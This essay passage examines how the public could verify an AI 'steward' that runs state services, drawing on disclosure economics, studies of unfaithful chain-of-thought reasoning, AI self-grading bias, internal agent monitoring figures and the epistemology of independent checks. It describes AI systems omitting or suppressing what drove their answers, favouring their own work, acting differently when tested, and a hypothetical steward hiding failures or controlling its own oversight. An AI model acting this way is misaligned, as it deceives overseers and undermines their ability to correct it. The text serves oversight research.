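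The steward's advantage depends on parliament's initial confidence in the plans and how much evidence it demands. If parliament required a 90% chance that a plan was beneficial, the steward could win approval for only a third of its plans, and nine-tenths of those would be beneficial. But if 60 plans out of 100 were beneficial, a parliament with a 50% standard would approve them all without a trial. The steward would then have no reason to offer one, and it would lose 40 approvals if a trial revealed the truth. A steward that people already trusted would therefore have the least to gain from a trial.

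A steward with goals closer to the public's doesn't always tell people more. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, bringing the sender's and receiver's preferences closer together can reduce how much information the sender conveys.

The model assumes that the steward can't hide or distort a result once it has one, which gives the steward a good deal of credibility. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is roughly true in some real settings. American prosecutors, for example, have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Somebody other than the steward would have to enforce such a rule. Allowing the steward to lie wouldn't help it with a fully rational parliament, which would discount reports that it knew might be false. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no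 other form of communication could win the steward more than 60 approvals. Real parliaments are less careful, so a dishonest steward might well do better.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists had reached a much more encouraging result thirty years earlier. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller who knows how many apples, from zero to 100, are in each box he sells. He needn't tell buyers, but he can't lie. If he labels a box "at least six apples", buyers will conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If he writes nothing, they will conclude that the box is empty. So even though he is the only seller and would like to hide a poor box, he does best to state the true number.

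Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of the facts he has about his product but can't misreport them. Buyers show what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be. His best strategy is then to disclose everything that matters to them.

If this worked for a steward, people could learn a lot from it without any other source. Suppose it published surgical waiting times for nine regions out of ten. Citizens would assume that the tenth had the longest waits they could imagine, and the steward would do better to publish the real figure unless it was just as bad. But the argument needs several conditions that might not hold:

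- The steward can't lie. Grossman's buyers can count the apples for nothing once they have bought the box. Most citizens can't count the patients on a waiting list.
- Citizens know that the steward has the information. If it might never have measured waiting times in the tenth region, its silence is much weaker evidence that they are bad.
- Citizens can tell when something is missing. Milgrom points out that his buyers must be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know".
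- Disclosure costs nothing, and citizens can take in everything that the steward discloses.

Milgrom worked out what happens if buyers can absorb only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium (a situation where neither side would gain by acting differently), the salesman reports the most favourable facts that will fit. Suppose a steward has 5,000 comparable indicators of how the health service is doing, and it shows citizens the 20 best because they will read only about that many. Rational citizens assume that the other 4,980 are no better than the worst one they have seen, so they aren't fooled, but they can't tell whether the rest are nearly as good or terrible.

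The argument also relies on people being suspicious enough of silence, and many aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld. The informed players predicted this accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected the others to do. Citizens could learn to be more suspicious if they regularly found out what the steward had withheld, but they might never find out if it kept the only records.

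Grossman also proposes warranties for cases where buyers can't verify quality even after a sale. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is made, but she will know if it breaks down. If good cars break down less often, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. A steward could similarly agree to give up control of the power grid if there are more than three days of power cuts in a year. Residents could enforce this without understanding how the grid works. It would be much harder to write a warranty against something only the steward would notice, such as the use of false figures to decide which patients get treatment.

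Grossman and Milgrom start with a seller who already has the information, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor decides what can be found out. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is the same even if the sender may withhold results, as long as it chooses publicly how much to learn and the audience can verify whatever it reveals. Parliament would treat a missing trial result as a failure, so the steward would gain nothing by hiding one. The steward would still get its 60 approvals, because neither it nor parliament would know which of the plans that passed the four-week trial would do harm later.

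A law that required the steward to publish everything it knew would leave it with a reason not to find things out. If it expected a long trial to go badly, it could run a short one and truthfully report that it had no evidence of harm. Parliament could prevent this by setting the length of the trials, but it would need to know how long harm usually took to appear, and the steward might be its only source for that.

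## What studies find when AI systems report on themselves

The calculations about honest and dishonest stewards used invented rates, because no AI steward exists and nobody can measure how often one would hide a failure. But researchers have measured how accurately current AI systems explain their answers and grade their own work. In each study, they could compare the system's report with evidence outside the report, such as a second run of the same question, human readers' ratings or an automatic log.

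There is less direct evidence on data. The closest study examined what companies tell governments about the AI products they sell. These reports come from the companies rather than the AI itself, but the companies, like a steward, have most of the facts and a stake in the verdict.

### Whether the stated reasoning includes what drove the answer

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if it mentions the things that influenced the answer. An AI steward asked why it had closed a rural clinic would probably give a similar account of its reasoning.

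In the standard test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model's answer changes from B to C, the hint very probably caused the change, since nothing else was different. The researcher then checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint. She can infer the hint's influence by comparing the two answers, without having to believe anything the model writes about itself.

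In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is a poor sign of faithfulness.

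Chen and colleagues also studied *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding answers that score well. When this training led models to exploit hints more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A steward that engineers selected for its ratings might likewise fail to mention how it raised them.

Young extended the test to twelve models from nine developers, all of them *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each model was given 498 questions, 300 on a wide range of academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. It answered each question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs across all the models. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that contained one, or about 29%.

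The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Across all the models, the share was 53.9% for hints that invited a model to flatter someone by agreeing and 35.5% for hints that played on its tendency to be consistent.

The difference between 40% and 90% matters a lot to someone reading an explanation. Suppose a steward refuses 1,000 applications for home care, and the applicant's address improperly influenced 300 of the refusals. If the steward acknowledges this influence 39.7% of the time, 181 of those 300 explanations omit it. Adding the 700 proper refusals makes 881 explanations that don't mention an address, and about one in five of these leaves out something that affected the decision. At 89.9%, only 30 of the 300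 would omit it, and about one in 24 of the explanations that don't mention an address would mislead the reader.

These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on how the researcher judges whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young used pattern matching and a panel of three AI judges, with another model as a check. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the flattery hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of method could therefore change any single rate considerably, but it could hardly explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models.

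Young also compared the models' private drafts with the answers that users see. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. A more innocent explanation may simply be that answers are short and leave out most of the draft. The keyword search is also a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint in its draft without admitting that it followed the hint. Either way, people who want to know why a steward did something would learn more from its drafts than from the explanation it wrote for them.

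Planted hints are artificial, and a model might report ordinary influences more faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithfulness without planted hints. One sign of it is giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments can't be what determined the answer, and a reader can tell this without knowing the length of either river. Models trained to reason at length generally did better on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

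Some results are much more favourable. Young reports that Feng and colleagues found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the study used only flattery hints. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model's apparent candour can therefore depend heavily on the test. Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be very useful to overseers even when it is incomplete. An overseer watching for sabotage doesn't need to see every influence on an answer, as long as plans for sabotage usually appear in the text.

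The general finding should apply to a steward, since its fluent explanation could also leave out what determined its decision. The percentages probably won't carry over, because a hint in an exam question is trivial and most of these models are far less capable than a steward would have to be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a steward might explain itself more carefully when it recognised a test.

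The method would also work for decisions that a steward makes many times. Officials could submit two applications for home care that differ only in the address, then compare the decisions with the steward's explanations. They could test a one-time decision, such as closing a clinic, only if they had a copy of the steward to run on altered records.

### Whether a model can report its own internal states

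A model's explanation might leave out an influence because the model had no access to it. People also often can't tell what made them choose one jar of jam over another. So it matters whether AI systems can observe their own workings at all.

AI systems can report on themselves accurately to some extent. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Researchers can easily check these predictions because they have the right answers and can count how often the model's confidence was justified. This ability would be valuable in a steward, because if nine-tenths of the forecasts it called 90% certain came true, people would know how much weight to put on the next one. But somebody would have to find out independently which forecasts had come true, and a model that can predict whether its answer is right may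 still be unable to report what produced it.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from ordinary prediction. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it was drawing on something about itself that the records didn't contain. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, which seriously limits what the result implies for questioning a steward about something like a national budget.

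Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested models' self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts, such as text in capital letters. He then added one of these patterns while the model was running and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. He knew the right answer because he had added the pattern himself. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when he added the pattern at the most effective strength and position. It almost never reported a thought when he had added nothing.

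With rates like these, a "yes" would be much stronger evidence than a "no". Suppose an auditor asks a steward whether a hidden consideration is affecting its work. If the steward says "yes" 20% of the time when there is one and never when there isn't, a "yes" settles the question. A "no" has a probability of 0.8 if there is a hidden consideration and 1 if there isn't, so it lowers the odds of one by only a fifth. An auditor who began at 50% should still be about 44% confident that a hidden consideration is present.

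This assumes that the steward answers as truthfully as it can. The experiment tested whether a model could notice something that it had no apparent reason to hide. Lindsey found that the most capable models he tested did best, so a steward might notice more than 20%. That would help the public only if the steward also reported what it noticed.

### Models that grade their own work

In its analyses, a steward would often be judging its own performance, for example when it concluded that a new screening programme had worked. AI developers already use models as graders because human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

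Zheng and colleagues also checked whether models favoured their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to conclude that the models were biased.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. The researchers then trained models to recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred what it had written. A model might therefore grade its own report unfairly even when the author's name has been removed.

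A model that gives itself high marks may deserve them, so the marks alone don't show bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to estimate how good each answer was. They then checked whether nine AI judges scored their own answers higher than the estimated quality explained. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and they also favoured answers from other models in their own families.

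The bias towards relatives is especially relevant to a steward because Parliament might ask an older version to review the current one's work, and the review could be too generous even if nobody intended it. These studies covered older models and mostly short texts, so they don't show how large the effect would be in such a review. Human ratings would also be harder to get for a steward's analyses. Most people can judge a news summary after reading the article, but few could judge an estimate of how many heart attacks a screening programme had prevented.

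### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an example of an AI developer using its own models to measure what those models were doing. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures, including a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, that would let the public follow how far AI had taken over the work of building AI.

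The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL0 means AI isn't involved in a task, and AL5 means it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

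Anthropic's own models used Slack messages and other internal records to rate how much of the work models like themselves had led. AI had probably written some of those records too, since it took part in nearly all the work.

The bias studies don't show whether such ratings would be too high or too low, because they measured whether models overrate the quality of their own writing, and a task can be at AL4 and still go badly. But a modest error could change the figure considerably. Suppose that exactly 90% of the work was truly at AL3 or AL4, and that the raters wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4. Then a reported 26% would mean a true figure of about 19%.

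The February result somewhat reduces this worry. If much of the work was already at AL3 in February, raters who wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 would have reported well over 1% at AL4, so a constant bias of that size is hard to reconcile with the February figure. This assumes that the raters were equally strict in both months, but a newer model might read the same records differently.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like the 26% figure. The evaluators could draw a random sample of tasks, interview the people who worked on them, and rate the tasks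 without seeing the models' ratings.

Anthropic had checked a similar AI rating in a study of Claude Code, its programming tool. A model read the transcript of each session and labelled what the session was for. Anthropic then compared the labels with the software's automatic logs, including whether anyone had added or deleted lines of code. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code.

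This is a good result, and the logs didn't depend on the model's reading of the transcript. But the company ran the check itself, and whether code changed is a fairly simple fact. A log of edited lines can't show whether a person directed a task closely or merely supervised it, which is the distinction between AL3 and AL4.

Ratings by employees would not automatically be better. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report Anthropic published in February and concluded that the report's survey about model use provided little evidence on the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

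ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an outside group, has since found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The finding is consistent with a large rise in AI-led work but doesn't confirm the 26% figure, because a company could double its speed whether AI led a tenth of the work or half of it.

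Anthropic's figures on its monitoring have a different weakness. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything improper or that the monitor rarely noticed when they did. Someone could find out which by planting improper actions among the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor blocked.

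A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. If a steward published figures like these about its own misconduct, people would be relying on software to choose nearly every case a human reviewer saw.

### What companies disclose about the AI they sell

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a standard form, called an AI FactSheet, for companies that want to sell them AI systems. Its 23 open questions cover topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Hundreds of companies have used the form. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

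In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from companies and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the FactSheets from 1 to 3 on a rubric that the Center for Democracy & Technology had published independently of the study, and settled disagreements by discussion.

The companies did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. They disclosed much less about how they built them. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, and a typical answer was that the company collected its data "with proprietary methods". In another ten, companies identified the type of data but rarely its exact origin.

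Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Some of the others included a number but not the test behind it, and one listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a publicly available dataset, so no buyer could have repeated them.

This silence would be surprising in Grossman's market of truthful sellers and suspicious buyers. The interviews help explain why real companies keep quiet. Companies that disclose risk losing a competitive advantage, because public-records laws let competitors read what a company tells a city. One company executive described the firm's methods as "our edge."

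Buyers also can't assume that a company has the information it leaves out. Many of these products are built on models from larger developers, who don't reveal what data they used. A company might leave an answer blank to hide bad news or protect a trade secret, or because it doesn't know the answer.

The companies also chose flattering measures. Asked about performance, one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. Several saw the form as a chance to advertise, and the coalition had encouraged this by putting completed forms in a public, searchable registry. Some agency staff cared more about what a product could do for them than about how it worked.

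The forms were more useful for starting a conversation. An official who reads that a company controls bias through "a mandatory human review process" can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the system. One agency employee described a company that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and didn't expect a trap. Most of the companies said they would support more rigorous evaluation. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start such conversations, alongside independent audits, trials and testing. They advise the coalition not to base its quality certificates on the forms alone.

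Some of this would not apply to a steward. It would have no competitors, and a law could require it to answer, whereas these companies volunteered. The preference for flattering measures seems more likely to carry over. A steward asked how well it decides which patients to treat first might truthfully reply that it now decides in four seconds. Follow-up questions would also be less useful if the steward were the only source for the answers.

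The sample was small, and the people interviewed came from organisations that had joined the coalition or were already evaluating or using AI. The scores also measure how much information a form discloses, not whether that information is true. The researchers could find what was missing by comparing each form with an outside list of what a buyer needs to know. To check whether a product answers 90% of questions correctly, a city would have to test it on questions whose answers the city already knew.

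## What makes a channel of information independent

A city that tests an AI product on questions whose answers it already knows has information that the seller didn't supply. To judge an AI steward, the public likewise needs channels of information that the steward can't control in any way. Such channels aren't easy to recognise, because a figure goes through many steps before anyone reads it, and the steward may control only one of those steps.

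People can follow a figure from beginning to end and ask at each stage whether the steward could change what arrives. They have to ask whether it *could*, because whether it *would* is what they are trying to find out. They would need to know:

- who chooses what to measure
- who collects the data
- who stores and transmits them
- who interprets them
- who pays or appoints the people who do all this

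### Following a death count through five stages

Suppose the steward reports a death rate of 9.1 per 1,000, and parliament checks it by sending volunteers to count the deaths in 40 of the country's 400 towns.

Suppose volunteers check the steward's figures by counting deaths in 40 of a country's 400 towns. The independence of this check depends partly on who chooses the towns and who decides which deaths to count. If the steward is hiding deaths in 40 of the 400 towns and also decides where the volunteers go, it can send them elsewhere, and they will find nothing wrong however carefully they count. If parliament draws the towns by lot, the volunteers have only about a 1% chance of missing every town with hidden deaths. Even then, a count limited to hospital deaths would miss patients whom the steward had sent home to die.

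The volunteers collect the data themselves, but they might rely on the steward without noticing. If they work from its list of addresses, they won't visit a house that isn't on the list. They can avoid this by walking down every street.

The counts then have to reach parliament. If the volunteers enter them in an app that runs on the steward's computers, the steward could change 312 deaths to 290. A simple precaution would be for the volunteers to pin a signed copy to the town hall door before sending the figures. The steward could still alter the figures it transmits, but anyone in the town could detect the change.

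Data collected independently of the steward can still be interpreted in a way that depends on it. Suppose volunteers correctly count 950 deaths in one town. The steward says that 104,400 people live there, which gives a death rate of 9.1 per 1,000. If the true population is 95,000, the rate is actually 10 per 1,000. The calculated rate depends on the steward's population figure, even though the volunteers' count doesn't depend on the steward.

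Finally, somebody pays the volunteers' expenses and appoints their organiser, which can affect the result even if nobody offers a bribe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among reports on research sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% among those on research sponsored by drug companies. The difference doesn't prove that money distorted the findings, since companies may have paid mostly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. But either way, a doctor who read only the company-sponsored research would have seen very little bad news. An organiser who has to ask the steward for next year's budget would also have a reason to avoid bad news.

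A channel is independent only if the steward has no power over what it reports at any stage. A steward that wants to hide deaths can do so at one stage even if the other four are sound. Independent evidence may also be available for one question but not another. The volunteers could provide independent evidence of how many people died, while evidence of the causes still had to come from the steward's medical records. An independent channel can still be wrong, since volunteers make mistakes, but the steward doesn't get to choose those mistakes.

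### Many voices with one origin

Five ministries that copy their answer from the steward provide no more evidence than one. Goldman illustrates the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, but someone who already knows what the guru thinks learns nothing by asking a follower. Similarly, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard the same story and none checked it.

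Goldman shows why using likelihood ratios. When a second person agrees with the first, the first person's ratio should be multiplied by this fraction:

probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true ÷ probability that the second agrees with the first if the claim is false

Suppose an inspector is four times as likely to confirm the steward's death toll if it is right as if it is wrong. If a second inspector is equally good and works separately, his confirmation multiplies that ratio by 4 again, to 16. A citizen who began at 50% should then be 94% confident in the figure once both inspectors confirm it. If the second inspector copies the first, he is certain to agree whether the figure is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 4.

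The second inspector's signature can be worthless even if he doesn't sign every report. Suppose he signs 80% of the first inspector's reports and is on holiday for the rest. His signature adds nothing if he is just as likely to sign a wrong report as a right one. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

People who have never met can also get their opinions from the same source. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume one expert's holding an opinion has no bearing on whether another holds it, unless we have evidence that it does. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. If the steward had written the textbook on how to classify deaths, a hundred auditors trained on it might all make the same mistake.

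AI has made the number of voices agreeing on a claim a less reliable sign of independent support. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) warns that coordinated groups of AI agents can make it look as though many unconnected people have reached the same conclusion about a health claim. An AI steward could use the same tactic, and so could someone trying to defend or attack a steward.

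### Followers who would have noticed a mistake

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that a follower's agreement often does count for something. Zach Barnett explains her argument in *Belief Dependence* with a story about a logic exam. A cheating student sees that Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have another. All three are about equally good at logic, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth.

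If Chad copied Beth's answer blindly, his answer adds no evidence to hers. But if he worked through her answer before copying it, the student has some reason to prefer it to Anna's, which nobody has checked. Even if Chad only checked that Beth was good at logic, his choice to copy her is some evidence that she is.

Goldman's fraction can accommodate this. Suppose the second inspector reads each report before signing it, and signs 90% of the correct ones but only 45% of the wrong ones. The fraction is 2 and the combined ratio is 8, which is the geometric mean of the ratios for an inspector who copies (4) and one who works separately (16). Goldman accepts that a second person can add support either by reaching the conclusion without the first person's help or by critically examining the first person's reasons. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about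 dependent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side.

Zach Barnett thinks independence depends on whether someone could have predicted the agreement in advance. In his example, Dawn uses a chicken's head movements to tell its sex, while millions of other people use the way it struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time. Dawn says one chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. They are all careful and rational, and none has copied anyone else. But if nobody ever misapplies either method, the millions were bound to agree with each other, so an onlooker should think the chicken equally likely to be male or female.

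The same could happen with a steward's critics. Suppose 1,000 honest statisticians download its death records and each calculates a rate of 9.1. Once one competent statistician had got that answer, anybody could have predicted the other 999 answers. Together they confirm the steward's arithmetic, but they would have got the same rate even if 9,000 deaths were missing from the records. So a follower has to be able to notice the kind of mistake that people are worried about, not just some mistakes.

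### Whether partial independence is enough

Complete independence would be very rare in a country with a steward. The volunteers might travel on its trains and charge their phones from its power grid. If parliament accepted only channels that the steward couldn't affect at all, it might have none. By Goldman's much weaker standard, a second opinion adds support if the second person is at least somewhat more likely to agree with a claim when it is true than when it is false.

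Some dependence can be useful. Jack Wright's *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024) describes two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some, but not enough, of the alternatives to a hypothesis. By explaining their reasons to each other, they may be able to rule out the rest. Each still thinks for herself, although their conclusions are no longer statistically independent.

Jack Wright uses this point against a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable when experts decide more autonomously. Experts who influence each other tend to agree more often. That could make their agreement better or worse evidence, depending on whether the extra agreement comes when they are right or when they are wrong.

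Suppose two inspectors each approve 80% of accurate figures and 20% of false ones. If they work separately, they will both approve 64% of accurate figures and 4% of false ones, so they are 16 times as likely to both approve an accurate figure as a false one. The table gives two ways they might influence each other instead, with each inspector's individual reliability unchanged.

| | Both approve an accurate figure | Both approve a false figure | Likelihood ratio |
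|---|---|---|---|
| They work separately | 64% | 4% | 16 |
| Discussion helps them recognise accurate figures | 76% | 4% | 19 |
| The same forged records fool them both | 64% | 20% | 3.2 |

With the forged records, two approvals are weaker evidence than one inspector's approval would be alone, because one approval has a ratio of 4.

A dishonest steward would interfere with a channel of information mainly when it had something to hide. Suppose inspectors can enter any hospital on 350 days of the year, but the steward may close the wards to them for "deep cleaning" on the other 15. The inspectors have access 96% of the time, but if the steward chooses the 15 days, it can use them to hide whatever it most wants to hide. If a flood or a train strike kept the inspectors out for 15 days, they would lose just as much data, but the steward wouldn't have chosen which.

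A partly independent channel is therefore enough if the steward can't choose when to exploit the remaining dependence. A channel that fails this test may still be useful alongside another with a different weakness. Suppose the steward stores the volunteers' counts, and a foreign university keeps its own records but can survey only the towns that the steward approves. To hide 9,000 deaths from both, the steward would have to alter the stored counts and keep the university out of every town where those deaths occurred. If it approved even one of those towns, the two sets of figures would disagree.

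Checkers with different training also help. Jack Wright points out that ten identical experts deciding separately would be like checking the same evidence ten times. An undertaker, an insurer and a nurse might look at the same list of deaths and notice different things missing.

### Who checks the checkers

If people must confirm every check with another check before relying on it, they can never rely on any. Volunteers, for example, can lie or miscount, so it seems somebody should check them, and then somebody should check that person. Courts avoid part of this problem with the rule that nobody should judge his own case. But Christensen (2018) says in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that a similar rule for beliefs would be harder to uphold, because people often have no choice but to judge how well they have been thinking.

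In *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, Fleisher proposes to stop the regress by adding a condition to reliabilism, which he calls *method coherence*. On his view, a belief is justified only if the method that produced it is reliable and has also passed enough tests against the person's other methods. Two methods pass a test if they lead to the same belief at about the same time, or to beliefs that support each other. For example, a man who sees a table and then stubs his toe on it has tested his sight against his sense of touch.

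Engineers test new instruments in this way. Fleisher supposes that the first radar speed gun was probably tried on a car that someone was also timing with a stopwatch over a measured stretch of road. Roxanne never checked her fuel gauge in any such way, so on his view she isn't justified even in believing that her tank is full. Most drivers are justified in such beliefs, because they notice how much fuel they put in when the gauge reads "half". They needn't think of this as a test or remember doing it.

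On this view, no method has to be beyond question. Fleisher compares the methods to people who set their watches by each other's without a master clock. He admits that this is circular in a sense, but denies that the circularity is objectionable, because no method can justify itself without support from others. He also says that passing tests against just one other method isn't enough.

This answer works well in ordinary life, and it would work for the volunteers. People could compare the count with the funerals they had attended, the new graves in the cemetery and the death notices in the newspaper. Any of these could be inaccurate, but a large error in the count would probably conflict with at least one.

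Fleisher's test works less well for a steward, because Fleisher doesn't explain how to tell one method from another. Suppose a citizen consults the steward's annual report, its hospital database and its telephone assistant, and all three agree. If these count as three methods, the steward passes the test, but asking who controls each stage would show that they are really one method.

Fleisher's condition also concerns tests a method has already passed, so a steward would keep its good record even if it had since replaced the town hall registers and the university survey. Fleisher doesn't require people to know that a method has passed its tests, so the members of parliament who trust the steward could be justified and still have no evidence to show the members who doubt it.

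In practice, parliament could stop checking when another check is no longer worth its cost. Suppose a team of volunteers has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If a second team counts the same town, and its honesty doesn't depend on the first team's, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 400. A third such team would reduce it to 1 in 8,000, and parliament might reasonably decide to spend the money on something else, even though it hadn't proved that the last team was honest. But if one corrupt official appoints all three teams, paying for the extra teams achieves nothing.

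### When the steward runs its own oversight

Parliament could also require the steward to publish more. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examines when this kind of remedy works, using six existing arrangements for governing AI or, in the case of nuclear inspection, a model that people have proposed for it. He finds a different form of opacity in each:

| Form of opacity | Example | Does disclosure solve it? |
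|---|---|---|
| Proprietary: the owner keeps the information secret | COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend | Yes |
| Complexity: there is too much to review | Over 1,250 AI medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Partly |
| Regulatory: unelected standards bodies turn legal principles into technical rules | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic: nobody can measure the thing directly | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
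| Adversarial: the system behaves differently when it detects a test | Advanced models that the UK AI Security Institute evaluates | No |
| Self-referential: the governed party runs the oversight | AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | No |

COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, so a trained reviewer could assess it if the owner had to reveal how it works. Disclosure does less for the companies' safety commitments, because the companies set the standards, run the tests and interpret the results. Outsiders could read every page and still have only the companies' judgement of themselves. (Anthropic's plan to admit outside evaluators would change this to some extent.)

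An AI steward could end up in charge of every stage of the process meant to govern it if it scheduled hospital inspections, hired the inspectors, stored their findings and summarised them for parliament. Any one of these jobs might look like routine administration. A longer summary would not make parliament's information any more independent of the steward.

But Rost goes slightly too far in ruling out disclosure here. A steward accused of hiding deaths could still publish the names of a town's dead for the townspeople to check.

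Rost also rated the six arrangements on six criteria, including accountability and whether the people affected can challenge decisions. He did all the rating himself, using his own framework, and he presents the patterns as hypotheses for other researchers to test. With only six cases, it is also hard to separate possible causes. The voluntary commitments did worst, rating poorly on all six criteria, but they combine the most capable AI with the weakest institutions, so either could be the cause. The FDA had only one poor rating, while the courts' use of sentencing programs had three, although the FDA deals with more sophisticated technology. This suggests that good institutions can make up for some of the difficulty of overseeing capable systems. The distinction between secrecy and self-run oversight would be useful even if another analyst rated every case differently.

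### Records of where information came from

A 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him. DeVerna and colleagues use the case to argue that nobody can oversee AI health advice properly while the only records of it are on the company's own platform.

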